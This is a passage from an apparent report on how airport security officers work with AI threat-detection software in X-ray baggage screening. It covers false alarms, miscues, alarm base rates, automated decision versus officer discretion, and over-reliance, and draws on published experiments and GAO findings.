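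The false-alarm group in the 2025 experiment saw the most unmarked weapons, since none of its 64 guns and knives had a frame. Its officers still found more knives than those in either group with miscues, so an unmarked knife was a smaller problem than a knife in an image with a frame in the wrong place. No group worked without software, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether officers would have found even more knives without an EDSCB.

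### False alarms

When the software frames a harmless object, the obvious clue to the false alarm is that the object doesn't look like a threat. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested how much this clue matters in *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020). They asked 120 psychology students to search 256 greyscale images of bags for guns and knives, with software that framed suspicious objects. For half the students, the false alarms marked objects shaped somewhat like a weapon; for the other half, they marked objects few people would mistake for one, such as a plastic box.

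The students did make use of the clue. Those whose false alarms marked obviously harmless objects separated dangerous bags from harmless ones better, with a d′ of 2.57 against 2.14. This measure is defined as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so that a higher d′ means better discrimination whatever the person's general readiness to report a threat. Working back from the reported averages for d′ and for that general readiness, students called about 20% of harmless bags dangerous when the false alarms marked look-alikes, and about 7% when they marked obviously harmless objects. They found a similar share of the weapons either way, roughly 90% and 87%.

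The students also complied with 79% of alarms in the look-alike condition and 70% in the other. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction, but the results and the discussion agree on this one.)

The look-alikes weren't very convincing. On a scale from 0 (implausible) to 1 (plausible), a separate group of viewers had given them an average of only 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the obviously harmless objects. More convincing look-alikes might mislead people more often. Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that as detection software improves, its remaining false alarms may become harder for people to recognise, because only the convincing look-alikes are left.

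It is less clear what this means for working officers, who have seen far more bags than psychology students. Chavaillaz and colleagues themselves advise testing with officers before anyone acts on results from novices. The 2025 experiment is somewhat reassuring, because its officers accepted correct explosives alarms far more often than wrong ones and so could usually tell the two apart.

An officer should be careful about applying the same clue to an explosives alarm, because an EDSCB responds to material rather than shape. A framed object that looks like an ordinary household item is good evidence against a knife alarm but much weaker evidence against an explosives alarm.

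It would be sensible for officers to identify the framed object before dismissing an APIDS alarm. "That is the handle of an umbrella" is a better reason to dismiss it than "that doesn't look like a gun". Officers can only do this if they know what ordinary objects look like in X-ray images, and Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest training them on everyday objects as well as threats.

Written explanation alone seems to achieve little. Half of the students in the 2020 experiment read additional instructions about why the software might fail, which emphasised that it could mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking weapon. They were no better at detection than the other students, and they took longer to confirm that a weapon was present (1.59 seconds on average, compared with 1.37). The instructions were short and included no interactive exercises, so the researchers recommend trying a fuller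 session with examples of wrongly framed objects and feedback on performance. The result still suggests that a paragraph on machine error in a manual may not be enough.

### Miscues

A miscue, in which the system marks a harmless object but misses a threat elsewhere in the image, looks exactly like a false alarm until the officer finds the threat. The officer may correctly decide that the marked object is harmless and still pass a bag with a knife in it. Nothing inside the frame shows that this has happened, so the officer must always finish searching the whole image after judging the marked area.

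In the 2025 experiment, officers in the two groups with miscues found significantly fewer knives than officers in the false-alarm group, a difference of about 8 percentage points. That figure probably understates the effect of a single miscue because it covers all 32 knives in the test. Only half of the knife images in the miscue group had a wrong frame, and only a quarter of those in the mixed group. If the wrong frames caused officers to miss knives only in the images where they appeared, the loss in those images was at least twice as large.

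Detection fell less for guns, which are easier to recognise. Officers in the mixed group found fewer guns than officers in the false-alarm group, but the miscue group did not differ significantly from either.

The mixed group saw half as many miscues as the miscue group but did no better on knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that officers in the miscue group learned to keep searching when they recognised a frame as wrong, because in their images a wrong frame always meant that a gun or knife lay elsewhere. In the mixed group, a wrong frame could just as easily mean that the bag was harmless. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, since the two groups' results for knives did not differ significantly.

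If this is correct, a course that taught miscues using only examples of miscues would teach officers a rule that fails at work, where nearly every bag with a wrong frame is harmless. Practice sets should therefore contain many more plain false alarms than miscues, and officers should have to finish the search in every case.

Officers are unlikely to learn about miscues from experience. Suppose that one bag in 1,000 contains a knife and that the software raises false alarms on 7% of bags, whether or not they contain a knife. A miscue on a knife would then occur about once in 14,000 bags, and an officer who missed the knife would usually not find out.

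Students did much worse in an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), *Effects of automation failure in a luggage screening task*. The students searched greyscale images for knives using software that framed suspicious areas. According to Huegli and colleagues, the frames helped when they were correct, especially if the software was reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the software framed the wrong place.

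Several differences could explain why the airport officers coped better. They were professionals, and their images were in colour, which makes prohibited items easier to find. Their software looked only for explosives, so a frame elsewhere in the image gave them no reason to think the software had checked for knives. An APIDS also looks for knives, so a frame in the wrong place might mislead officers more than an EDSCB frame does. If so, the 8-point loss would underestimate the loss on APIDS lanes, but no published experiment with officers has tested this.

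Removing the frame wouldn't obviously help. The doctoral thesis *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared a circle around the suspected item with a coloured border around the entire image. The circle narrows the area to search, but it can cause attentional tunnelling, in which a viewer neglects everything outside it. Participants nevertheless relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border, and their eye movements showed that they spent longer inspecting the target.

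The 2025 experiment did not record eye movements, so it is unclear whether officers stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame or looked at the knife without recognising it. Response times don't show which happened, since they were about the same in all three groups. The answer matters for training because officers who stop too early need practice in completing the search, while those who look at a knife and don't recognise it need more image training.

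CASRA's eye-tracking experiment on APIDS could help answer this. As of July 2026, more than a year after announcing the experiment, CASRA had published no results, and its list of recent posts in October mentions none.

Nobody has yet shown that training reduces the harm from miscues. Huegli and colleagues name training on alarm resolution as a subject for future research. In the meantime, they recommend automated decision for explosives alarms, with officers still inspecting every image. That inspection matters because the officer at the search table needs to know about any knife the frame didn't mark.

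### Errors that develop after installation

An officer may learn all four cases on one version of the software and then work with another. Manufacturers issue new versions, someone may change the settings, and scanners age. Each of these can change how often errors occur without any obvious sign on the screen.

Settings are the easiest to misread. Detection software raises an alarm when the evidence for a threat passes a threshold, so a lower threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. The EDSCB in the hundred-bag example has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 12.5%. If its manufacturer raised the threshold until false alarms halved, the hit rate would fall to about 61%, assuming the standard model behind d′ and no other change. Officers would notice fewer alarms but could not easily tell that the software also missed more bombs, so they might well conclude that it had improved.

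A better algorithm can reduce false alarms without this drawback, so officers need to know which kind of change has taken place. By June 2023, TSA had updated the algorithm in its body scanners at about 340 airports, and it expected the update to improve detection as well as reduce false alarms. In October 2023, GAO told Congress that about 52% of passengers had received a pat-down in TSA's 2022 assessment, compared with 25 to 27% at selected airports after the update. These were TSA's own preliminary figures, and pat-down rates alone are not enough to tell whether detection improved. But because searches had roughly halved, officers used to the old version would have had to relearn what to expect.

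Ageing and poor maintenance are harder to notice. In its 2019 report, GAO found that TSA certified equipment before installation but did not ensure that it still met detection requirements afterwards. When the Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports in 2015 and 2016, some no longer met the requirements. TSA officials blamed inadequate maintenance and said they had since introduced better controls. These results show that detection equipment can deteriorate unnoticed, but they do not show how often an EDSCB or APIDS deteriorates, because neither type of equipment tested was a baggage scanner with AI software.

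TSA's officers were already calibrating their machines regularly, but this did not rule out such failures. For explosives detection systems, they run a manufacturer's test kit with items of various densities through the machine and confirm that it appears correctly on the monitor. As GAO explained in 2023, this shows that the machine basically works, but a machine can pass even when its detection has deteriorated. Officers who carry out the test should know this, because they could easily take a pass as a reason to trust an unmarked image later that day.

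In 2020, TSA adopted a policy of reviewing equipment after installation. In December 2023, it specified reviews every two to three years, which led GAO to close its recommendation to develop a review process. GAO's recommendation to carry out that process remains open. In February 2026, TSA said it had developed and carried out an image quality test for body scanners and developed a test plan to measure deterioration in CT scanners. GAO has not yet assessed the results.

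TSA measures image quality because it can't test scanners with live explosives in an airport. GAO accepts this substitute if TSA links the measurements to laboratory tests with real explosives and establishes how poor an image can get before detection declines. But a new version of the AI software might miss more items even if the scanner's image stays as sharp as before. An image test wouldn't reveal this, so someone also has to test the software.

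ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper that the United States presented to a regional meeting of aviation directors, describes a strategy American authorities are developing to test whether algorithms respond to actual threats or to irrelevant details in the image. The paper also mentions hands-on training for TSA staff in AI operations and system troubleshooting, but it gives no syllabus, so it is unclear whether officers learn to recognise machine errors or mainly how to get a machine working again.

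Officers' reports can reveal problems that routine tests aren't designed to find. When GAO visited four airports for a 2022 report, officers in all 12 of its discussion groups said that body scanners raised frequent alarms on certain passengers, including transgender passengers and people with religious headwear or certain hairstyles. TSA knew of many of these concerns but had not collected data on how often these passengers received additional screening. It later planned to measure how often the scanners raised alarms, what share of those were false and what caused them.

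Reports like these mostly reveal false alarms, since an officer who searches a passenger or bag and finds nothing knows that the alarm was wrong. Officers learn of a machine miss only if somebody finds the item anyway. An officer who finds a weapon in an unmarked image should therefore report the software's failure as well as the weapon, and include the lane, the time and the software version so that a technician can check whether the software was meant to detect that item. Officers will hardly ever be able to make such a report at a lane with image on alarm only.

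## How often an alarm is right and who may dismiss it

Officers can report false alarms more easily than threats the machine misses, and they have far more false alarms to report. At an airport checkpoint nearly every alarm is false, even with good software, because so few passengers carry a bomb or a gun. Officers notice this, and many come to dismiss correct alarms. Researchers and regulators have therefore disagreed about whether an officer should be able to dismiss an explosives alarm.

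### Working out the share of correct alarms

Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the software's hit rate (H), its false alarm rate (F) and the prevalence (p), here the share of bags that contain something the software should detect. Out of all bags, a share p × H contain such an item and trigger an alarm. A share (1 − p) × F are harmless and trigger one anyway. So

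PPV = (p × H) / (p × H + (1 − p) × F).

Suppose a million bags pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them contain a threat. The software has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones (5% of the other 999,900 bags), so about 1 in 556 alarms is correct. An officer who checks 385 alarms has about an even chance of seeing no correct ones.

The software in this example is decent. Its alarms multiply the odds that a bag contains a threat by H/F, which is 18. But the odds start at about 1 to 10,000, so after an alarm they are still only about 18 to 10,000.

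Covert tests and threat image projection (TIP) increase how often the officer encounters a threat, real or simulated. Suppose they raise the prevalence to 2%, and the software marks test items as it would mark real threats.

| In a million bags | Real threats only | With test items |
|---|---|---|
| Bags with a real or test item | 100 | 20,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18,000 |
| False alarms | 49,995 | 49,000 |
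| Share of alarms that are correct | about 1 in 556 | about 27% |

Only 90 of the 18,000 correct alarms in the right-hand column concern a real threat. The tests make alarms more believable without making real threats more common, which is a good reason to have the tests. This benefit disappears if the software doesn't mark test items, because officers would then find thousands of them without help from the alarms and could reasonably conclude that the alarms are useless.

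The PPV is probably even lower than 27% for an EDSCB, which looks only for explosives. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), real and simulated explosives together appear in about 1–2% of images. At 1%, the PPV in this example falls to about 15%.

A trainer can learn almost nothing about how officers should treat a product's alarms from its overall accuracy. With only 100 real threats in a million bags, the software is right about 95% of the bags, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of them.

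### Why officers dismiss correct alarms

Designers of safety equipment usually accept many false alarms to avoid misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and notes that frequent false alarms reduce people's trust in the system and make them respond to it more slowly and less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

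The effect can easily develop when officers resolve alarms on screen. If an officer sends an alarmed bag to be searched, a colleague nearly always finds nothing, and the queue grows in the meantime. If the officer dismisses the alarm, they never learn whether the decision was right unless the bag contained a test item. Almost all the feedback the officer gets therefore favours dismissal.

Dismissing alarms also has some logic. People who can't check an alarm themselves will make the fewest mistakes if they dismiss it whenever the PPV is below 0.5. In the example with only real threats, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 555 times out of 556.

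This reasoning wrongly treats a needless search and a missed bomb as equally bad. Searching the bag is worthwhile if missing a bomb is more than 555 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, and few people would deny that it is. So an officer who says "it's nearly always wrong" is correct, but that isn't a reason to ignore the alarm. A course can teach this quickly, though officers may still not act on it when they face a long queue.

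The rarity of threats affects detection even when officers work without software. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that officers detect fewer threats when threats are rare because they become less inclined to report one. The rarity of threats and the long run of false alarms thus both give an officer at a real checkpoint reason to pass a doubtful bag.

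### How many correct alarms officers ignored

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) measured the cry-wolf effect with 122 airport officers. (Hügli is the Huegli of the later experiments.) The officers searched two-view X-ray images for guns, knives, complete bombs and explosive material on its own, using a simulated EDSCB with on-screen alarm resolution.

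The researchers compared three versions of the software. CASRA's account, which Huegli wrote, gives these figures:

| Software | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV | Alarms on which officers acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High hit rate | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Low false alarm rate | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

The high-hit-rate version resembled the two-view equipment airports used at the time. The low-false-alarm version was equally good at separating explosives from harmless material (d′ was about 1.9 for both), but needed stronger evidence to raise an alarm. The remaining version simulated an airport that switches on the high-hit-rate software for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk. This cuts hits and false alarms by the same proportion, so the PPV stays at 0.3.

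Overall accuracy would have been a poor way to rank these versions. The published rates imply that roughly 8% of the images contained explosives. At that prevalence, the version that detected only 21% of the explosives classified 89% of images correctly, while the version that detected 86% classified only 80% correctly. Hügli and colleagues therefore recommend describing such software by its d′ and PPV instead of by accuracy alone.

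In all three cases, the officers acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. Perfect judgement would have produced the same figures, but the officers made mistakes. With the high-hit-rate software, they ignored about half of the correct alarms for explosive material on its own. They acted on about 30% of alarms overall only because they also accepted some false ones.

As a result, officers and software together found fewer of these explosives than the software found by itself. They did much better with complete bombs, which have other parts that trained officers can learn to recognise. Together they detected between 79% and 88% of the complete bombs, far more than two of the three software versions detected alone.

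Raising the PPV to 0.5 made officers more willing to act, but officers and software together still found less of the bare explosive material than the software alone. An airport that chooses this higher-PPV setting to win back its officers' confidence will also miss more bombs, because the low-false-alarm software missed 40% of the explosives, compared with 14% for the high-hit-rate version.

Hügli and colleagues conclude that officers need clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when the PPV is below 0.5. CASRA more specifically advises telling officers to send every alarmed bag to a further search. This advice applies to practically all equipment. If 2% of images contain an explosive and the hit rate is 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% before half the alarms were correct. At a prevalence of 1%, it would have to fall to 0.9%. Published false alarm rates for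 two-view EDSCB start at 6%.

At a real checkpoint with a prevalence of 1–2%, the high-hit-rate software would have a PPV of only 4–8%, compared with 30% in the laboratory. If officers' willingness to act fell with the PPV, they would ignore far more than half of the correct alarms. Nobody has shown that their willingness falls this far, and officers may ignore fewer alarms at an airport because a missed bomb there has real consequences. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than in the laboratory.

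### The argument for automated decision

The case for taking the decision away from officers runs as follows:

1. Officers can't reliably tell a correct explosives alarm from a false one by looking at the image.
2. If they have the power to dismiss alarms, they will therefore dismiss some correct ones.
3. A further search can settle the question at a cost the airport can afford.
4. So every explosives alarm should lead to a further search.

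Let H be the share of bombs that the software marks, c the share of correct alarms that officers accept, and u the share of unmarked bombs that officers find. Under on-screen alarm resolution, officers and software together find H × c + (1 − H) × u of the bombs. Under automated decision, they find H + (1 − H) × u. The difference is H × (1 − c), the share of bombs that the software marks but officers dismiss, which is never negative. Automated decision could lose this advantage only if officers who can't overrule the alarm searched unmarked images much less carefully, so that u fell.

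The comparison by Hättenschwiler and colleagues described earlier favoured automated decision. It consisted of two experiments with officers from two international airports. The officers differed in how long they had worked and how familiar they were with automated aids.

Experienced officers detected complete bombs well without help, and the software improved only their detection of explosive material that wasn't part of a bomb. For officers with less than a year in the job, it substantially improved detection of both. Experience may not fully explain this difference, since familiarity with such aids could also have affected the results.

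Yanik Sterchi, one of the researchers, summarises the results in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (2019). On-screen resolution helped only inexperienced officers, and only with complete bombs. Detection improved for explosive material on its own only when officers could not dismiss an alarm. On this evidence, an airport that bought an EDSCB to find such material would gain nothing from it if officers could overrule its alarms.

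Automated decision found more explosives, as the arithmetic predicts. The experiments are more useful for showing how large (1 − c) is for working officers. It was large enough to cancel the software's benefit for the material that officers most need help with. CASRA describes the results as similar to those of the 2020 experiment, in which officers ignored about half of the correct alarms on such material. The software in that experiment analysed only one view of each bag, so the later experiment shows that adding a second view didn't eliminate the problem.

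According to CASRA, most countries that use EDSCB had adopted automated decision by 2021. European rules now require it for newer equipment. The dispute still matters for older European scanners, for countries that still resolve explosives alarms on screen, and for anyone deciding how to handle weapons alarms.

### Can officers tell correct alarms from false ones?

The argument starts from a real limitation of X-ray images, which is that bare explosive material often looks like any other organic mass. An officer who looks at it for longer doesn't necessarily learn more. In a presentation that ICAO published, CASRA put an explosive beside a harmless substance, first in a photograph and then in an X-ray image, to show that people need a machine to tell the materials apart.

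Yet officers distinguish correct alarms from false ones better than chance. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, which used bombs inside electronic devices, the simulated EDSCB raised 12 correct and 34 false alarms, for a PPV of 26%. When the devices went through the scanner separately, officers accepted 58% of the correct alarms and 13% of the false ones. When the devices stayed in the bags, they accepted 46% of the correct alarms and 8% of the false ones.

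This ability saves a lot of searching. With the devices outside the bags, an average officer would have sent about 11 of the 46 alarmed images to a search, and about 7 of those would have contained a bomb. The share of searches that found a bomb would have risen from 26% to about 61%, but the officer would also have dismissed the other 5 bombs that the software had found.

Officers can therefore tell true alarms from false ones to some extent, but not well enough to be allowed to overrule the software. The software alone found 75% of the bombs. The published averages imply that officers and software together found about 54% with the devices outside the bags and 39% with them inside. Officers would have found more bombs by accepting every alarm and not searching the other images at all.

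The overall compliance rate would not have shown that officers dismissed 42% of the correct alarms when the devices were outside the bags. They acted on about 25% of all alarms, almost exactly the share that were correct.

Officers would avoid far more needless searches per wrongly dismissed bomb at a real checkpoint than in the experiment, where they avoided about 6. If they had the same habits in the million-bag example with 100 real threats, they would avoid about 43,500 needless searches and dismiss correct alarms on 38 threats, or about 1,150 searches for each threat. These numbers depend on an invented prevalence, but they help frame the dispute as whether catching one more bomb is worth 1,150 searches. Most people would say it is, provided that the airport can carry them out.

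A better objection is that officers might learn to use their discretion well. The officers in the 2022 experiment knew the software's hit rate and false alarm rate and had practised on 56 images with feedback. But if the practice images had the same mix as the test, they contained only about 7 alarms, of which perhaps 2 were correct. The experiment shows that officers with this much preparation dismiss too many correct alarms, but it didn't test whether a thorough course in alarm resolution would prevent this.

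Some evidence points towards a middle way in which officers keep the decision but follow a set procedure. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, studied officers who moved from flat X-ray images to three-dimensional ones, and concluded that an on-screen alarm resolution protocol had the potential to improve their detection. This is the closest thing to evidence that a set procedure could make officers' discretion safer, but it is a cautious conclusion from a conference paper that was not peer reviewed, and it concerns hold baggage.

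In the United States, officers use such a protocol, set by TSA, to resolve alarms from the CT scanners that screen checked bags, according to a report by the US National Academies. The report also distinguishes two sources of false alarms, the machine and the officer. The machine may misidentify a harmless substance as an explosive, or treat several harmless items as one object that meets its criteria. The officer who investigates the alarm may then make the same kind of mistake. Training can reduce only the officer's mistakes, because reducing the machine's requires a change to the software.

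The 2022 results give little support to the idea that officers dismiss alarms because they distrust the software, or that a course should aim to restore their trust. Huegli and colleagues measured officers' trust with a 12-item questionnaire and found no significant correlation between the answers of 59 officers and their willingness to act on alarms. The sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship, but the correlation for correct alarms was slightly negative (−0.22), so there is no sign that officers who trusted the software more followed its alarms more often.

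### Can airports afford to search every alarmed bag?

Whether officers have time to search every bag the software flags depends mainly on the false alarm rate. Suppose a lane handles 200 bags an hour. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the software sends about 10 harmless bags an hour to the search table, or one every six minutes. At 20%, it sends about 40, or one every minute and a half. These are in addition to the bags that officers send there for other reasons.

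Sterchi and Schwaninger studied the effect on queues in a 2015 computer simulation that modelled different groups of officers, 15 false alarm rates, and searches of different lengths. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), they ran 192 combinations 200 times each, with every run simulating one hour, for a total of 38,400 hours. A trial at a real checkpoint would have taken about six years.

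Fewer passengers got through security as the software's false alarm rate rose. More got through when searches were faster and when officers raised few false alarms of their own, because the bags officers reject are searched at the same table. Based on this work, CASRA considers it feasible to search 5% of bags in response to alarms without adding staff, but calls 20% impractical.

This leaves much of the 6–20% range unsettled. The premise is probably true near the lower end with little change to staffing, but near the upper end an airport would have to pay for more officers and search tables or accept longer queues.

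According to CASRA, by 2021 some two-view systems with updated algorithms had hit rates above 80% and false alarm rates below 10%. CT systems seemed likely to get false alarm rates below 5%, although this estimate came from airports and manufacturers, not published tests. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the British transport department considers the false alarm rates of current systems workable, but the article gives no figures.

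Fewer false alarms should also help on-screen resolution somewhat, because officers would have less reason to disbelieve the software. But at a false alarm rate of 5%, a hit rate of 90% and a prevalence of 1–2%, the PPV is still only 15–27%, below the 30% at which officers in the 2020 experiment ignored half of the correct alarms on difficult items. Better CT software could therefore make automated decision practical well before it makes it safe to let officers dismiss alarms.

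The argument also depends on the further search finding the explosive. The 2022 experiment counted a bomb as found once the officer at the screen rejected the bag, so it didn't test the search itself. The officer at the search table faces the same run of false alarms and may come to expect harmless bags too. Trace detection offers some protection because it doesn't rely on the officer's eyes alone, but a hurried swab could still miss the explosive after a correct alarm. An airport that adopts automated decision but neglects its search table may only move the cry-wolf effect from the screen to the table.

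On balance, the argument holds for explosives when the false alarm rate is low enough for the airport to search every alarmed bag properly. Officers can recognise many false alarms, but they also dismiss too many correct ones, and they do worst with explosives, which the software is meant to find.

The argument is much weaker for alarms on guns and knives. Officers can often check these by looking, which is presumably why European rules let them resolve APIDS alarms. In Zhou's subway simulation, students using plain "Danger" and "Safe" messages had a higher d′ than the software alone, by about 70% with the least accurate software, 41% with the middle version and 11% with the most accurate. This suggests that an officer's judgement adds less as weapons software improves. But the sample was very small, and Zhou excluded one participant for scoring below the software, which biases the comparison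 in favour of people.

### What each arrangement asks of training

In on-screen alarm resolution, officers judge the marked area, so they need practice in judging it. A practice set needs many false alarms and many more correct ones than a checkpoint produces, because with a realistic set officers might work through hundreds of alarms before they met a correct one. Officers should learn after each decision whether they were right. The trainer should also tell them that correct alarms are much rarer at work, and explain why a rare correct alarm still justifies many searches.

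Officers also need a rule for doubtful cases, such as the European rule that sends unidentified articles to another screening method. Training can make officers more willing to apply it. In research that Sterchi summarises, officers were able to report threats more readily, and they found more unfamiliar threats when they did. Officers who were good at recognising everyday objects also found more unfamiliar threats. A course could therefore give officers practice on ordinary objects and teach them to send bags to a search on less suspicion, as long as the airport accepts the extra searches.

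Automated decision makes the response to an alarm much simpler because the bag has to go to a further search. Officers can't disobey if the conveyor diverts the bag automatically, but if the airport relies on an instruction, a busy officer may start making exceptions for bags that look harmless. CASRA cites earlier research in which clear instructions helped to avoid the cry-wolf effect, but the 2020 experiment didn't test such instructions. Officers are more likely to follow the instruction if they understand why they should obey a system whose alarms are mostly false.

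It is also easier to check whether officers followed a rule than whether they used good judgement. When officers must send every alarmed bag to a search, any compliance figure below 100% means someone broke the rule.

The harder part of training for automated decision is teaching officers to search every image fully, even when the bag is already on its way to the search table. In the 2022 experiment, officers missed most of the bombs that the software had not framed, so training must cover more than obeying the software. Officers at the search table also need training, above all in treating each bag that triggers an alarm as a possible bomb, even after a long series of harmless ones.

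Officers at a lane with both EDSCB and APIDS need both skills at once, so they must know which program drew each frame. Trainers should find out how the lane's equipment shows the difference between the two kinds of alarm, and have officers practise with both in the same session.

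## Over-reliance: what it is and when it occurs

Officers give the software too little weight when they dismiss correct alarms, but they can also give it too much, by passing a bag because it has no alarm or rejecting one because it has. An officer who passes a bag after the software misses a knife has not necessarily relied on the software too much. The officer might have missed the same knife working alone, and even an officer who uses good software well will sometimes be wrong along with it. Identifying over-reliance therefore first requires a benchmark for how much reliance would have been right.

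### The best an officer and a machine can do together

The detection measure d′ is how much more suspicious dangerous bags look to an officer than harmless bags do, on average, measured in standard deviations. An officer who guesses has a d′ of 0. An officer with a d′ of 2.0 and no bias toward clearing or rejecting bags finds 84% of prohibited items and wrongly rejects 16% of harmless bags.

Now suppose software with a d′ of 1.5 examines the same bags and gives each one a score for how suspicious it is. The best way to combine the two is to multiply each one's evidence by its own d′ and add the results. Dangerous bags then score 2.0 × 2.0 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.25 points higher than harmless ones on average. If the officer and the software make their errors independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5. Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 gives a combined d′ of 2.5. In general,

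d′ (together) = √(d′ (officer)² + d′ (machine)²).

Under this formula, the less accurate partner always improves the pair's detection. Even an officer who is much less accurate than the software would therefore reduce detection somewhat by ignoring her own judgement.

A yes-or-no alarm can't reach this ideal because it discards the score. The officer sees the same frame whether the score barely passed the software's threshold or far exceeded it. If the software in this example had a neutral threshold and half the bags were dangerous, the best possible d′ with a yes-or-no alarm would be about 2.35 instead of 2.5.

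To reach even 2.35, the officer has to change how much evidence she demands. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, says the cutoff for reporting an item should move after each cue, according to how likely an item now is. The officer should therefore need less suspicion to reject a bag after an alarm than without one.

How much more evidence an officer can reasonably demand before rejecting an unmarked bag depends on the software's hit rate (H) and false alarm rate (F). The absence of an alarm divides the odds that a bag contains an item by (1 − F)/(1 − H). For software with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, that factor is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so an officer can reasonably demand 9.5 times as much evidence as she would at a lane without software. Demanding more than that is over-reliance on the absence of an alarm. For a knife at a lane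 with only an EDSCB, the factor is 1 because the software isn't designed to detect knives, so any reliance on the absence of an alarm is over-reliance.

It is optimistic to assume that the officer's errors and the system's errors are independent. An officer and an APIDS both recognize a gun or knife by its shape, so an item that one misses is probably harder than average for the other to detect. An EDSCB responds to material, while the officer looks for the parts of a bomb, so their errors may overlap less.

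People in laboratories generally fall short of the benchmark when they use an aid. To study this shortfall, *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley) compared people who had a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley) found the same shortfall in simulated screening. People come closer to the ideal when the aid is poor, which *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett's 2018 thesis) explains by noting that the best strategy is to ignore an aid as it becomes worthless. A shortfall alone doesn't show over-reliance, because people can fall below the ideal by following the aid too much or too little.

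### Complacency, automation bias and justified trust

An officer can over-rely on the machine during the search or when making a decision. Complacency leads her to check the machine's work too little during the search. Automation bias leads her to give its output too much weight in the decision, even with the evidence in front of her. Her trust is justified when she searches as thoroughly as the machine's error rate warrants and then uses its output to adjust, by the right amount, how much evidence she needs to report a threat.

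Researchers don't always separate automation bias from complacency. Huegli and colleagues (2022) describe automation bias as using automation in place of an informed decision. They say it can lead to omission errors, in which both the software and the officer miss an item. But they also attribute these errors to inadequate monitoring, which is closer to complacency. The distinction matters because an officer who never looked at a knife and an officer who saw it but convinced herself it wasn't a threat need different help.

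An officer at an APIDS lane may work with software that is more accurate than she is. If she passes a bag the software did not mark, and it turns out to contain a knife, did she rely on the software too much?

Suppose the airport wants to search any bag with at least a 1 in 100 chance of containing a knife, and the software has the same 90% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate as in the earlier example. The answer depends on what the officer saw.

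| What the officer saw | Chance of a knife on her evidence alone | Chance once she allows for the missing alarm | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faint, doubtful shape | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 470 | Pass |
| A fairly clear shape | 1 in 5 | about 1 in 39 | Search |
| A faint shape, of a kind the software detects only half the time | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 94 | Search |

In the first case she was right to pass the bag, even though a knife got through. She would have searched it at a lane without software, so the software contributed to the miss, but an officer who relied on the software this way would make fewer mistakes overall than one who disregarded it. In the second case she should have searched the bag, and passing it because there was no alarm was automation bias. If she hardly looked at the image, she was complacent, even if the knife had been too faint for her to find.

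In the last row, the officer has the same evidence as in the first, but the right decision is different because the software is worse at this kind of item. Officers usually can't know this, because even a course that teaches the software's hit rate will probably teach only an average. An officer who applies that average to a difficult item will rely on the software too much, through no fault of her own.

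The benchmark is more useful to trainers and researchers than to officers, who will not calculate odds while people are queuing. Trainers and researchers can use it to compare how much officers rely on software with how much they should.

### Experts relied more than novices, and were right to

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) found that experts relied more on the software and novices more on their own judgment. The researchers had expected the opposite.

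Thirty certified officers and 31 students searched 265 greyscale images for guns and knives. Half the images contained one. Half of each group had an aid and could choose between no cue, a frame around the whole bag and a frame around the suspected item. The aid was 75% reliable. It gave false alarms and miscues, but it raised an alarm for every dangerous bag. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

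The officers were much better at the task, with an average d′ of 2.31 against 1.32. The aid improved the students' detection but made no significant difference to the officers'. Yet the officers who used it followed it more:

| | Officers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (reported an item when the aid gave an alarm) | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance (passed the bag when the aid gave no alarm) | 96% | 88% |

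Every bag without an alarm was harmless, so the right level of reliance was 100%, and even 96% was not over-reliance. The officers were closer to 100% than the students. Neither group relied on the aid too much, although participants had no way of knowing this at the start. Three of the 15 officers with access to the aid chose never to use it, and the researchers left them out of these figures.

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that officers use an aid to confirm what they already think, while novices base their decisions on it. But the researchers didn't ask participants how they used the aid, and the correlation they cite in support wasn't significant. A simpler explanation is that better searchers agree more often with a fairly accurate aid because they are right more often themselves. If so, people can show high compliance and reliance without deferring to the aid.

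Officers and students gave the aid similar trust ratings, averaging 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who trusted it more also complied more, but officers' trust ratings were not linked to their compliance. To judge whether an officer over-relies on software, a trainer should therefore watch what the officer does instead of using a questionnaire. The experiment can't show what happens when software misses an item, because the aid it tested never missed one.

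### Difficult images

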